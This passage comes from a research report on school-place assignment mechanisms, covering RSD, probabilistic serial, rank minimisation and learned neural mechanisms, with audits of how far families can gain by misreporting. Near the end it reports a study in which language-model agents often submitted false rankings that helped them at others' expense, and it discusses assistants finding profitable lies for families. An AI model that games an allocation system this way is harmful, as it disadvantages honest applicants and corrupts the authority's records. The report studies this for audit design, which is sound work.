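| A, C, B | 1 | 16.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 16.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 16.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 16.7% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 16.7% | 4.8% | 0.5% |

At φ = 0.5, 57 per cent of families rank A first, compared with a third under uniform preferences. The next table shows exact results for three families whose rankings follow this model.

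| | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three rankings are the same | 2.8% | 7.1% | 30.8% |
| Average rank under RSD | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Average rank under RM | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.69 |

RM's lead over RSD hardly changes across the columns, but identical rankings are eleven times as common in the last column as in the first. When rankings are identical, RM cannot improve on RSD, because every assignment has the same total rank, but it still rewards lying. A test on uniform preferences would therefore estimate RM's average benefit about right but give far too little weight to one of its worst cases.

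A single Mallows model still does not account for where families live. Suppose a city has schools N1 and N2 in the north and S1 and S2 in the south. Half the families rank them N1, N2, S1, S2, and the other half S1, S2, N1, N2. The model can make these two lists equally common only if the reference ranking lies midway between them, such as N1, S1, S2, N2. At φ = 0.5, that ranking would be four times as common as either real list, although no family holds it. A researcher can give each neighbourhood its own reference ranking, but then needs real data to choose those rankings.

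In the model, a swap between someone's top two schools is also no less likely than a swap between their bottom two, though families probably have firmer views about their favourites. The rankings it produces are complete and do not show how much a family values each school. Shortening the lists does not by itself make them realistic. A thesis by Vuorinen, motivated by New York's system, studies serial dictatorship when students may list only a few schools, but its model still has them choose those schools uniformly at random.

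### RSD and PS on New York applications

Economists have compared the older mechanisms on real applications, and the results indicate how much a learned mechanism could improve on them. The New York test of RSD and PS mentioned in the first section comes from Pathak's *Lotteries in Student Assignment* (2006). It covered 8,255 students who had no place after the main round in 2003–04. They could list up to 12 of 108 programmes in a supplementary round, where schools had no priorities.

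| | RSD | PS |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 4,999 | 5,016 |
| Second choice | 1,489 | 1,502 |
| Third choice | 604 | 613 |
| Fourth to twelfth choice | 944 | 954 |
| No place | 219 | 171 |

Probabilistic serial (PS) gave half of the students a better lottery than random serial dictatorship (RSD) by the strict standard of stochastic dominance, while RSD gave 6 per cent a better one. Most differences were tiny. The median student's chance of getting their first choice was 0.03 percentage points higher under PS, but one student's chance of getting one of their top two choices rose by 16.6 points.

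PS also left 48 fewer students without a place than RSD did, and gave slightly more students their first choice, their second choice and every later choice down to the twelfth. Yet the average rank among students with a place works out at 1.876 under PS and 1.871 under RSD. PS looks worse on this measure because the extra students it placed tended to get lower choices, and the RSD average leaves those students out.

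Che and Kojima (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms*, explain why the two rules differ so little in a big district. Their main example extends the four-family case from the first section to schools with more seats. Half the students prefer A and half prefer B. RSD sometimes gives a student the less preferred of the two, while PS never does. A student's chance of this under RSD falls from 8.3 per cent with one seat at each school to 3.1 per cent with ten and about 1 per cent with a hundred, because random variation averages out over more draws.

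Their general proof requires the number of types of place to stay fixed while the number of copies of each grows. They also show that the two rules still generally differ at any finite size. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* has a related result for large markets, where choosing uniformly at random among Pareto-efficient rules also becomes efficient.

### Rank minimisation on Budapest applications

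PS and RSD are closely related, so a small gap between them does not mean that other rules would give similar results. RM achieves a much better average rank than the other rules, but the size of its advantage depends on the data. The first section gave Ortega and Klein's results from lists submitted in Budapest. *Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022), an earlier version of their study, also reports simulations with uniform preferences and a test on complete rankings that researchers had estimated from the Budapest lists.

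| Average rank | RM | Top trading cycles | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform preferences, 100 students and 100 seats | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Uniform preferences, 500 students and 500 seats | 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Budapest, submitted lists | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Budapest, estimated complete rankings | 2.7 | 8.9 | 12.3 |

In the uniform simulations, which have one seat per school, the gap between RM and top trading cycles grows with the market. With 500 students, it is about ten times as large as on the submitted lists. Uniform preferences can also give misleading results on envy. In theory, a third of students in a large uniform market have justified envy under RM, compared with 39 per cent under top trading cycles. On the submitted lists in Budapest, the shares were 46 per cent under RM and 45 per cent under top trading cycles, and RM produced about a fifth more cases than top trading cycles in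 which a student had a justified claim to a particular school.

The last two rows of the table use the same students, but the gap between RM and top trading cycles is about 0.4 of a rank in one and 6.2 ranks in the other. This is partly because students listed only about four of the 244 schools. A student who gets none of them is unplaced and left out of the average, while with a complete ranking the same student might be counted as getting their fortieth choice. With the submitted lists, each rule left about a quarter of students unplaced. That share is artificially high because Budapest had many more seats than students, and Ortega and Klein cut the schools' capacities to match the number of students.

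The estimated rankings depend on assumptions about schools that students did not list. The researchers assumed that students did not use strategies that could only hurt them, such as listing a school they like less above one they like more. They also assumed that the actual assignment was stable, so the model infers that students prefer the school they got to any school that would have admitted them but that they did not apply to. This inference is reasonable for schools the family knows, but the estimated order of schools it has never heard of reflects the model's assumptions more than the family's preferences. Many of the 6.2 ranks may lie among such schools.

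Short lists also cause a problem for RM itself. Ortega and Klein count having no place as one rank below the last school on a student's list. Suppose one seat is left at school A. Family 1 lists only A, and Family 2 lists A and then five other schools, all of them full. If Family 1 gets the seat, the ranks add up to 1 + 7 = 8. If Family 2 gets it, they add up to 2 + 1 = 3, so RM always gives the seat to Family 2. A family can therefore gain by adding schools it has no chance of getting. A network trained to minimise the same total would also learn to favour long lists. An authority could prevent this by using the same large penalty for every unplaced student.

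### How much gain is left

On the submitted lists in Budapest, choosing between top trading cycles and RM by coin toss would improve the average rank by about 0.2 over top trading cycles alone. A learned mechanism would justify its complexity to a district only if it did better than this coin toss without giving applicants more to gain from misreporting their preferences. On the New York lists, PS, a hand-written mechanism, already places the 48 extra students.

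Ranks may also exaggerate what families gain. *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets* (Che and Tercieux, 2018) proves that under broad conditions, all Pareto-efficient mechanisms give people nearly the same distribution of utilities as the market grows. The result allows for both shared and individual tastes. It is compatible with the table above because utility and rank are different measures. Suppose a student's values for 500 schools are random numbers between 0 and 1. The student's k-th choice is then worth 1 − k/501 on average, so improving the average rank from 5.8 to 1.8 adds only 0.008 to the value of the student's school.

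A real family might find only two schools tolerable, in which case a difference of four ranks would matter a great deal. Submitted rankings do not show how much more a family likes one school than the next, so a district needs other evidence, such as how far families are willing to travel, to judge whether a better average rank is worth having.

The design of the lottery, which involves no learning, can matter more than the choice between RSD and PS. Pathak also ran DA on the New York lists with one lottery number per student, which makes DA the same as RSD, and 60.6 per cent got their first choice. Using a separate lottery at each school lowered that share to 47.2 per cent and raised the number without a place from 219 to 682. City officials had favoured separate lotteries because they thought it unfair for one bad number to put a child last at every school. A district that runs DA with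 separate lotteries and has no other priorities would probably gain more by switching to a single lottery than by training a network.

### Why a submitted list is not a true preference

All these comparisons treat submitted lists as honest, but there are several reasons to doubt this, including limits on list length. RSD is strategy-proof if families can list every school they would accept. If a family can list only one, it has to consider its chance of getting into its favourite. New York's limit of 12 was generous, but 38 per cent of the students in Pathak's data listed 12 schools, so some of them may have left out a popular school to make room for a safer one.

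People also misreport when they have nothing to gain, which casts some doubt on the Budapest lists even though Hungary uses DA. Ortega and Klein cite a laboratory experiment in which only about 40 per cent of participants ranked truthfully under DA, compared with about 70 per cent under a modified version that is more efficient but not strategy-proof. The earlier version of their study also cites evidence of such misreporting in real admissions. A district that uses a strategy-proof mechanism may therefore still collect untruthful rankings, and a model trained on them will reflect those errors.

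Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that parents form their preferences as they gather information, and that these preferences depend on how much time they have and whom they know. In San Francisco, parents could choose among 72 elementary schools. Many went on several school tours and relied heavily on other parents' opinions. White, better-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred the same few schools. A Mallows model with one reference ranking would miss this agreement, because the agreement is within social circles rather than across the whole city. Parents' lists could also change if the district published better information, even with the same schools and mechanism.

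### What went wrong in San Francisco

These problems added up in San Francisco. The school district adopted a version of top trading cycles in 2011, letting families list as many schools as they wanted, and voted in 2018 to replace it. In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) compared the designers' assumptions with what families did. They interviewed 13 parents, read 128 online posts by parents who had used the system, and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

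The designers had assumed that families would find clear information, understand the procedure and rank schools honestly. But none of the parents interviewed felt that they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although chance only broke ties between students with the same priority. They also exchanged contradictory strategies. One parent had heard both that it was best to list as many schools as possible and that listing only two would improve the chance of getting them. The second claim is wrong under top trading cycles, and a family that listed only two schools could end up with neither.

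Children from areas with the lowest test scores had priority at most schools, and their families listed an average of 5.5 schools on their applications. Other families listed 11.6, and white families 16.5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the long lists reflect strategic behaviour by families with more resources. They may be right, but an honest family with many acceptable schools would also submit a long list, since there was no limit. Robertson and colleagues also note that families with priority had less need of a long list, because 96 per cent of them got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of the others, and that some families may have lacked the time to research more schools. The lists alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

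The designers had also assumed that letting families apply anywhere would give everyone the same opportunities. One mother, who had no car, said that the school staff had suggested for her child with special needs was three blocks uphill. On average, students with priority enrolled in schools where 45 per cent of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57 per cent at other students' schools. The system would still score extremely well for the priority group on a test that counted only first choices.

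The interviews are more useful for explaining the numbers than for estimating how common each problem was. Robertson and colleagues recruited parents through online parenting groups, and every household that answered their survey included someone with a university degree. They acknowledge that low-income, Black and Hispanic families are underrepresented. Those families may face different obstacles, and they probably face more of them.

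### Designing a test on real applications

A district that wants to test a learned mechanism should start with several years of its own applications, including each family's list, rough location and priorities, along with the schools' actual capacities. In these records, families' choices overlap, depend on where they live and often cover only a few schools. Rankings drawn uniformly at random lack these patterns.

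The records do not show what families think of schools they left off their lists. A choice model can estimate this. In a simple version, a family's score for a school is

appeal of the school − 0.5 × distance in kilometres + random taste,

and the family ranks schools by score. Suppose school A has an appeal of 2 and school B an appeal of 1. A family 4 km from A and 1 km from B has scores of 0 and 0.5 before the random part. In the standard logit version of the model, it prefers B with probability 0.62. A family 1 km from A and 4 km from B prefers A with probability 0.92. The model can therefore reproduce both popularity and neighbourhood patterns. In practice, researchers would estimate the appeal of each school and the effect of distance from the lists, and add factors such as siblings and language programmes.

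Any such estimate depends on how the researchers interpret the lists. They can assume the lists are fully honest or make weaker assumptions, like those behind the estimated Budapest rankings. They can treat unlisted schools as unacceptable or let the model estimate where those schools would rank. The two Budapest results show that this can change the size of the gain more than tenfold, so the test should cover each reasonable combination of assumptions. If a learned mechanism beats the simpler rules under only one combination, its advantage depends on preferences that nobody has observed.

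A mechanism such as MenuNet takes the whole market as its input, so a district with 10,000 applications a year gets only one real training case from each year. Sun and Yokoo used 1,000 simulated cases for each market size. A district with ten years of records would have to create most of its cases by drawing families at random from past years or by simulating them with the choice model. All the cases based on one year share that year's popular schools, so they vary much less than their number suggests.

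Researchers should keep at least one whole later year out of the training data and fix the model and its settings before testing on it. If they instead split one year's families at random into training and test groups, the mechanism would already have learned which schools were popular that year. By a later year, a school may have opened, closed or gained a reputation, as might happen when the district uses the mechanism for real. The choice model should also be tested on how well it predicts families' ranked lists from a year it has not seen.

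The test should run every rule on the same lists, priorities and capacities. It should include the district's current rule, RSD or DA with a single lottery, RM, and a coin toss between the strongest of these. Results for each held-out year should appear separately, because each year is only one market and a lead that disappears in the second year may have been luck.

The results should also count every student, showing how many got their first, second and later choices and how many were unplaced. This avoids the problem with the New York figures. The rank of the worst-placed student is worth reporting, but it depends on a single child, so the share of students who do very badly is a more stable measure. On the estimated rankings in Budapest, fewer than 2 per cent of students got their tenth choice or worse under RM, compared with 16 per cent under top trading cycles and 41 per cent under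 DA. The district should break these figures down by neighbourhood, priority group and length of list, and check which schools students are assigned to as well as how they ranked those schools.

Past lists cannot show how families would behave under a new rule. In Ortega and Klein's simulations of lying under RM, students used simple tricks, such as moving the school they would have got to the bottom of their list. The average rank stayed stable partly because the gains of students who lied and the losses of other students, usually one or two ranks each, nearly cancelled out. A district should therefore report the results of honest families separately. Ortega and Klein suggest a laboratory experiment to see how people respond to RM.

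A simulation on local data can influence a real decision. Robertson and Salehi describe how Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed San Francisco officials in 2014 simulations of what would happen if local children got priority over those from underserved areas. The simulations indicated that the change would hinder equal access to good schools, and the district rejected it.

Housing needs a different kind of replay, in which past vacancies appear in the order they arose, the mechanism has no information about later ones, and applicants can refuse an offer or leave the list. A new mechanism would change waiting times, so applicants might not make the same choices as before, and the test shouldn't reuse those choices unchanged. The choice model has to include waiting time, and the researchers have to recalculate waits and choices together until they are consistent.

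## Measuring how far a learned mechanism can be manipulated

Replaying past applications shows how good the matches would be if families submitted the same lists as before. A district also needs to know how much a family could gain by submitting a different list. The structure of NeuralSD and MenuNet rules out any gain from misreporting rankings, so they don't need to be tested for it. For EMERGENT, or for a network trained with a penalty on lying, someone has to search for lies that would help a family or prove a limit on how much a family could gain by lying.

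### An audit, step by step

An auditor should test the complete system that would assign real families, including any lottery or repair that follows the network. The steps are:

1. Choose many sets of rankings, from past applications where possible, and include contested ones in which families want the same schools.
2. Pick a family and record its chance of getting each school when everyone submits the chosen rankings.
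3. Replace this family's list with a false one, keep all the others fixed, and record the new chances.
4. Compare the two results, treating the original list as the family's true preferences.
5. Try other false lists and keep the one that helps the family most.
6. Repeat for other families and other sets of rankings, then report the average gain, the largest gain and the share of families that could gain.

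Expected utilities depend on how much the family values each school, so the auditor should try several sets of values, including those of a family that cares only about its first choice and those of a family almost indifferent between its top two. The stochastic-dominance violation covers all of these cases at once. It is the largest increase in the chance of getting one of its true top k schools that a family can achieve by misreporting its preferences.

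With three families, an auditor can check every case. Each family faces 36 possible combinations of the other two families' lists and has five false lists to try. Under rank minimisation (RM) with random ties, a family can gain by submitting a false list in 13 of the 36 combinations. When preferences are uniformly distributed, the average violation is 0.16 and the largest is 0.5.

In one of the worst cases, Families 1 and 2 rank A, B, C and Family 3 ranks C, A, B. If all three report honestly, Family 3 gets C and the other two each have an even chance of A. If Family 1 instead reports A, C, B, giving it B would add 3 to the total rank rather than 2, so RM always gives it A and gives Family 2 B. Family 1 has turned an even chance of A into a certainty, which the average of 0.16 does not show.

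### Too many lies to try

Checking every false ranking soon becomes impossible, because n places can be ranked in n! ways. That is 5,040 for seven places, 3.6 million for ten and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A New York family that lists 12 of 700 programmes has about 10³⁴ possible lists. Auditors therefore test a random sample of false rankings, as Tasnim and colleagues did in their larger markets, but the largest gain found in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest possible gain.

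Testing a random sample of false rankings can miss the most beneficial one. Suppose seven families all rank seven places in the same order, and one of them values its first choice at 10, its second at 9 and the rest at nothing. Under RM, if that family ranks truthfully, it has an equal chance of every place, for an expected value of 19/7, or 2.71. If it swaps its top two, it gets its second choice for certain, worth 9. Only 16 of the 5,039 possible false rankings bring any gain, and none of the others is worth more than 4.5. An auditor who tried 100 false rankings at random would miss the best one 98 per cent of the time, and would find none that brings a gain 73 per cent of the time.

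A local search starts from the honest list and tries small changes. A list of seven places allows only six swaps of neighbours, and one of these is the best lie in the example. But local search can also miss useful lies. Suppose Family 1 ranks A, B, C, D, while three other families have A, C and D as their respective first choices and all put B last. RM gives B to Family 1, which appears to mind it least. No single swap of neighbours changes this, so a search that stops when no swap helps would stop at once. But if Family 1 also puts B last, two assignments tie and it has an even chance of A.

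Parents could easily think of this trick, and Ortega and Klein's simulated students used a version of it. An auditor's search should therefore also include moving an unpopular school to the bottom of the list, shortening the list, and padding it with schools that are certain to be full. Starting the local search from many lists also helps.

Gradient search suits reports that are numbers, such as bids in an auction. The program works out which small change in a bid would raise the bidder's utility fastest, makes that change and repeats. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested this search on auction networks small enough to compute the true maximum gain. After 1,000 steps, the average gain the search had found was only about 60 to 80 per cent of the average true maximum. The two averages came from different random samples of bids, so the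 percentages are approximate. Rankings do not change smoothly, so a gradient search would need a smoothed version of them. The auditor would then have to convert any promising result into a real list and test it again.

With a random mechanism, an audit can also overstate the gain from lying. Suppose the auditor estimates a family's utility for each list from 100 draws, with a typical error of 0.03, and tries 1,000 lies that don't actually change that utility. The best-scoring lie will appear to raise it by about 0.1. The auditor can correct for this by picking the best lie on one set of draws and measuring its value on a fresh set.

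### What a sample can guarantee

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, show how far an auditor can trust results from a sample. For each combination of true preferences and lie, they take the average gain over the reports that others are likely to make. Their target is the largest of these averages. The auditor estimates it from N sampled sets of the others' reports, and with probability 1 − δ the true value exceeds the estimate by at most

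2√[(2d/N) ln(eN/d)] + 2√[ln(2n/δ)/(2N)].

Here n is the number of people, utilities lie between −1 and 1, and d measures how complicated the utility functions are. If d is 10 and there are seven people, then at 95 per cent confidence the error is at most 0.29 with 10,000 samples and 0.035 with a million. Balcan and colleagues work out the details for several kinds of auction, but not for neural networks.

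For one fixed mechanism that takes rankings, a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit. The auditor needs to estimate each person's chance of getting a school in each possible group of schools, for every list they could submit. With seven people, that is about 4.4 million chances. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.031 with 95 per cent confidence, and therefore any gain to within 0.062. With twenty people, 10,000 samples are still enough to estimate any gain to within about 0.11, but the auditor would have to run 2.4 × 10¹⁸ lists per person on every sample, which is impractical.

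Averaging over the others' reports also hides how much a well-informed family could gain by misreporting. With uniform preferences, every school is equally likely to be popular, so a family that knows nothing about the other lists does best under RM by being honest. The measure used by Balcan and colleagues is then exactly zero, but RM's violation is 0.16 on average and 0.5 at worst when the family knows the other lists. Real families fall somewhere in between, since they usually know which schools are popular. Balcan and colleagues say that samples cannot measure the worst case. Their guarantee also assumes that people's preferences are independent, which is doubtful for neighbours who swap advice, although they prove a weaker version without that assumption.

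An auditor can at least use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share of families who could gain a lot by lying. Suppose the auditor picks 1,000 families at random, checks every lie each could tell, and finds no family that could gain more than 0.05. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of all families could gain more than that. In a city with 68,000 applicants, that is up to about 200 families.

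### Certifying a trained network

Formal certification covers every possible lie without trying each one. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive inputs and otherwise output zero. An integer program can describe such a network exactly, using a yes-or-no variable for each unit. A solver then searches for the lie with the largest gain, ruling out whole groups of possibilities at a time.

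Curry and colleagues computed certificates for auction networks with up to three bidders and three items. Each certificate gives the exact maximum that one bidder could gain by misreporting, with the others' bids fixed, and applies only to that set of bids. Computing one took 72 seconds on average with three bidders and three items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items. In the smaller auctions, the average gain was usually below 1 per cent of the most that a bidder could get, but in a few cases it was around 5 per cent.

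Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, went further and certified networks as strategy-proof for all possible bids at once. They could do so because a single-item allocation is strategy-proof with suitable payments as long as a winning bidder would still win after raising their bid. For each bidder and each rival, an integer program searches for a case where raising the bid makes the bidder lose. If none of the programs finds one, the network is certified. Otherwise, the researchers train it further on the failures and, as a last resort, raise the winner's price until no failures remain.

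The auctions had two to five bidders, and the networks had to be tiny for the solver to handle them. Even so, average revenue was within 0.3 per cent of a theoretical upper limit with two bidders and within 0.9 per cent with five.

Both studies show how manipulability can make a learned mechanism look better than it is. In one setting where the best strategy-proof auction earns 0.55, the networks trained by Curry and colleagues earned between 0.57 and 0.59, but only because bidders could still gain by lying. When Guo and colleagues forced a network of the same type to be exactly strategy-proof, hand-written auctions sometimes earned more than the network did. An average rank better than RSD's is suspect for the same reason if researchers calculated it from honest reports even though the mechanism rewards lying.

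Nobody appears to have certified a learned matching mechanism in this way. The two-sided network of Ravindranath and colleagues divides scores by their sums, which an ordinary integer program cannot represent exactly. Curry and colleagues had to replace a similar step in their auctions. EMERGENT would be even harder to certify, because it runs its network once for every pair it matches and multiplies the results to get the probability of an assignment. Multiplying variables slows the solver down. With one bidder and two items, certificates took 7.2 seconds for a design that multiplied variables and 0.03 seconds for one that did not. A certificate also applies only to the network as trained, so an authority that retrains the network needs a new certificate.

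### A guarantee from randomness

A designer can prove a limit in advance if the mechanism draws assignments with known odds. Suppose it draws each assignment with a probability proportional to exp(−total rank/T), as in the exact sampler discussed for EMERGENT. A family that changes its list can change the rank of the place it receives by at most n − 1, so the total rank of any assignment changes by at most n − 1 too. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most exp((n − 1)/T). The same limit applies to the sum of all the weights, by which the mechanism divides. A lie can therefore multiply the probability of any assignment by at most

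exp(2(n − 1)/T).

The family's expected utility is an average over assignments, so the same limit applies to it, provided that no place has a negative value.

In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar made this kind of argument for a much wider class of mechanisms. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's data can barely change the probability of any outcome. They showed that a person then has little to gain by lying, whatever their utilities.

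The guarantee leaves the mechanism barely better than a blind draw. Limiting the gain from lying to 10 per cent with seven people requires a T of about 126. An assignment that gives everyone their first choice is then only 1.4 times as likely as one that gives everyone their last. With uniform preferences, the average rank is 3.97, compared with 4 for a blind draw. RSD achieves 1.96, and no one can gain by lying. At any market size, the average rank under this guarantee is only about 0.8 per cent better than in a blind draw.

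The general bound is loose because it ignores that an honest list already puts the family's best schools at the top. A lie can move one of a family's true top k schools up by at most k − 1 ranks, and can move a school outside that group down by at most n − k − 1. The odds of getting a school in the group therefore rise by a factor of at most exp((n − 2)/T). This holds for every k, so it also limits the gain in expected utility. With three people and T = 1, the general bound is a factor of 54.6 and the tighter one is 2.72. The largest gain found in an exact check of every case is a factor of 1.54, for a family that cares only about its first choice and raises its chance of getting it from 29 to 45 per cent.

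With seven people, the tighter bound allows the temperature T to fall to about 52 for the same 10 per cent limit. The average rank then improves only to about 3.92, so the guarantee still depends on near-random assignment. A designer who wants useful matches has to use a lower temperature and measure the gains from manipulation instead of relying on the bound.

Neither bound applies directly to EMERGENT. For its stated reward of 1/(1 + total rank), the same reasoning limits the gain to a factor of (2n/(n + 1))², or about 3.1 with seven people. A trained model may depart from the intended probabilities. If each probability could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.05, a 10 per cent limit on the gain would become 21 per cent.

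Two other methods remove the remaining incentive to lie, but neither suits school places. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) adds payments that make honesty exactly optimal. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) describes running, with a small probability, a second mechanism that strictly punishes false reports. With rankings, the punishment can be too weak. A family that likes its second and third choices almost equally loses almost nothing when it is punished for swapping them, and under an exponential sampler that swap can raise its chance of getting its first choice.

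Randomness also weakens the incentive to report honestly. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) points out that a false report may leave a person no worse off under a differentially private mechanism. A parent who wrongly believes that misreporting helps would then have little reason to stop.

### Lies outside the ranking

A family can also misstate the facts that determine its priority. Suppose a school with 60 seats admits children from its zone first. Fifty children from the zone apply, and 100 other families draw lots for the remaining ten seats. A family outside the zone has a 10 per cent chance, but a false address inside the zone guarantees it a seat if undetected. Even if the district catches half of all false addresses and gives those families nothing, lying raises the chance from 10 to 50 per cent, far more than most lies about rankings could.

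An auditor can treat such facts as part of the report and search them in the same way. This is often easier than searching rankings because there are fewer possibilities. With 50 zones and ten income bands, for example, a family has only 499 false combinations to try. For a housing score based on an interview, the auditor can change one answer at a time and see how far the applicant moves up the list. On the new Los Angeles questionnaire, one false answer about a recent detention could supply almost a third of the points needed for the supportive housing flag. How often such lies would go undetected depends on what the agency checks against its records.

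Even under RSD, where no family can gain by misreporting alone, a group can gain by misreporting together. In the earlier four-family example, where two families like A best and two like B, RSD sometimes gives a family the other pair's favourite. If each pair agrees to rank the other pair's favourite last, this never happens, and every family's chance of its first choice rises from 5/12 to 1/2, so all four gain. The agreement is fragile because each family would do even better by returning to its honest list while the others kept to the agreement.

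Other groups may gain at the expense of outsiders, and searching for such plans is much harder because two families ranking seven places have about 25 million possible pairs of lists. The exponential bound does extend to groups, and McSherry and Talwar show that this kind of resilience is a general property of differentially private mechanisms. Each extra member multiplies the bound by the same factor, so at T = 126 a group of three could raise a member's expected utility by at most 33 per cent.

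Reports can also influence later rounds. Balcan and colleagues note that an auction in which honesty is the best strategy in a single round generally loses that property if the organiser uses the bids to adjust later auctions. The same problem arises if a district retrains a mechanism on each year's lists. A family with a younger child might submit a list that barely worsens its placement this year but shifts next year's mechanism in its favour. One list among thousands will rarely matter, but fifty coordinated ones might. An auditor can test this by retraining the model with and without the altered lists and comparing the younger children's chances. At MenuNet's training speed, 100 such tests with 1,000 students would take about 17 hours.

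### Advice from language models

Many families stay honest because finding a profitable lie takes time and knowledge, both of which language models could supply. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferences to represent and let them choose which rankings to submit. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent had full information about the preferences and the matching rule. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, set of preferences and setting (jobs, high schools or nurseries).

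One of the rules was efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), which reruns DA after cancelling applications that displaced someone else without helping the applicant. It produces better matches for applicants than DA but is not strategy-proof.

| Rule | Strategy-proof | Honest reports, language models | Honest reports, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
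| DA | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| EADA | No | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for DA and EADA come from the two sets of preferences in which participants can benefit from lying under EADA. The comparison with RSD is less exact because participants in those experiments had different instructions.

Under the Boston mechanism, the agents lied often, and those who did usually got a better place, partly by leaving others with worse ones. Under EADA, their lies often left them worse off. They also made mistakes under top trading cycles, where lying cannot help. Gemini was typically honest only 70 to 90 per cent of the time there. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets with such agents may need stricter strategy-proofness than markets with people alone. The agents knew everyone's preferences, which made lying easier than it would be for a real family. But GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning turned off,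 and both models are now well behind the best available, so current models may find lies that these ones missed.

For RSD and DA, easily available advice could be helpful. Parents in San Francisco exchanged contradictory strategies, and an AI assistant that advised them to rank schools honestly would protect them and give the district more accurate lists. Under a mechanism with small incentives to lie, easily available advice makes lying more likely. Suppose a lie would raise a family's expected utility by 0.02, but finding it takes an evening that the family values at 0.05. The family stays honest. If an assistant can find the lie in a minute, the family no longer has that reason to be honest. A low average gain from lying is then less reassuring, because an assistant can identify the families with the most to gain.

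Widely used assistants may also give many families the same advice. The three families in the earlier example all rank A, B, C and value them at 10, 9 and 0. The next table shows their expected utilities under RM when some of them put B first and A second.

| Families that put B first | Utility of each of them | Utility of each honest family |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.33 |
| One | 9.00 | 5.00 |
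| Two | 4.50 | 10.00 |
| Three | 6.33 | – |

A family gains from the lie if it is the only one to use it. If two use it, they compete for B and the honest family gets A. If all three use it, nobody gains, and the authority's records wrongly show B as everyone's favourite. A standard audit would find only the single family's gain, from 6.33 to 9. An auditor can ask the leading models for advice as a parent would, then test each suggestion first with one family following it and then with many.

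## Explaining an assignment to the person it affects

An audit measures how a mechanism treats families in general, but a family that doesn't get a place may want to know why, what it could have done differently, and whether the authority applied the same rule to everyone. Each question requires different information, so an authority that can answer one may be unable to answer the others.

Many authorities explain little even when the mechanism is simple. Over a million parents in the UK apply for school places each year. According to *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), these parents learn which school their child got but very little about how the child's circumstances led to it, and many who are disappointed phone the authority. The paper proposes decision letters tailored to each child. What an authority could write in such a letter depends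 on the mechanism.

### Cut-offs and New York's lottery numbers

Under DA, every full school has a cut-off, which is the lowest priority among the students it admitted. Each student gets the school they ranked highest among those that had room or whose cut-off they met. An authority can therefore explain a rejection in one sentence: "Everyone who got a seat at this school had higher priority than you." Because DA is strategy-proof, no other list would have got the student into that school.

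New York sorts the applicants to a programme by priority group and breaks ties within a group by lottery number. New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* gives the example of a school with 15 seats and 20 applicants. The ten applicants from Brooklyn have priority and all get in, and the other ten compete for the remaining five seats. Suppose the fifth-best number among those ten begins with 74. A child whose number begins with 9A can then learn that they missed out because they were in the second priority group and the last seat went to a number beginning with 74.

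Each number is a string of 32 characters. The numbers are sorted from lowest to highest, with the digits 0 to 9 coming before the letters A to F. The first two characters have 256 possible values, enough to work out a rough position. For example, DC stands for 13 × 16 + 12 = 220, so 220/256, or 86 per cent, of numbers come before it. *'Hunger Games' vs. 'hidden gems'* (Gould, 2026) describes a 13-year-old in about that position. By mid-November, ahead of the December 4, 2026 application deadline, her mother had toured 27 high schools in six weeks, looking for ones that might still have a seat for her.

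Such a number is less bad than it sounds. The 86 per cent are ahead of the girl only at programmes they also apply to, and only if she doesn't have higher priority there. Many of those ahead of her at a programme will also get a place somewhere they like better. New York City Public Schools describes a child who starts 75th out of 100 applicants and moves up to 45th because 30 of those ahead match with a school they prefer.

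The city shows families which priority groups received offers, but apparently not the lottery number at which offers stopped, so families have to estimate it. For a programme with 1,000 applicants and 150 offers, the unofficial site NYC-SIFT estimates the cut-off at numbers beginning with 26, because 15 per cent of numbers come before that. But if about 40 per cent of the applicants with good numbers match elsewhere, as in the city's example, offers reach the 250th applicant and the cut-off moves to 40. Families would not have to estimate if the city published the actual cut-offs after each round.

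New York City explains the priority groups and the order of the numbers, and it publishes the code that generates them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal paper, therefore goes too far when it describes the city's process as "not disclosed to parents or students".

### What a family could have done differently

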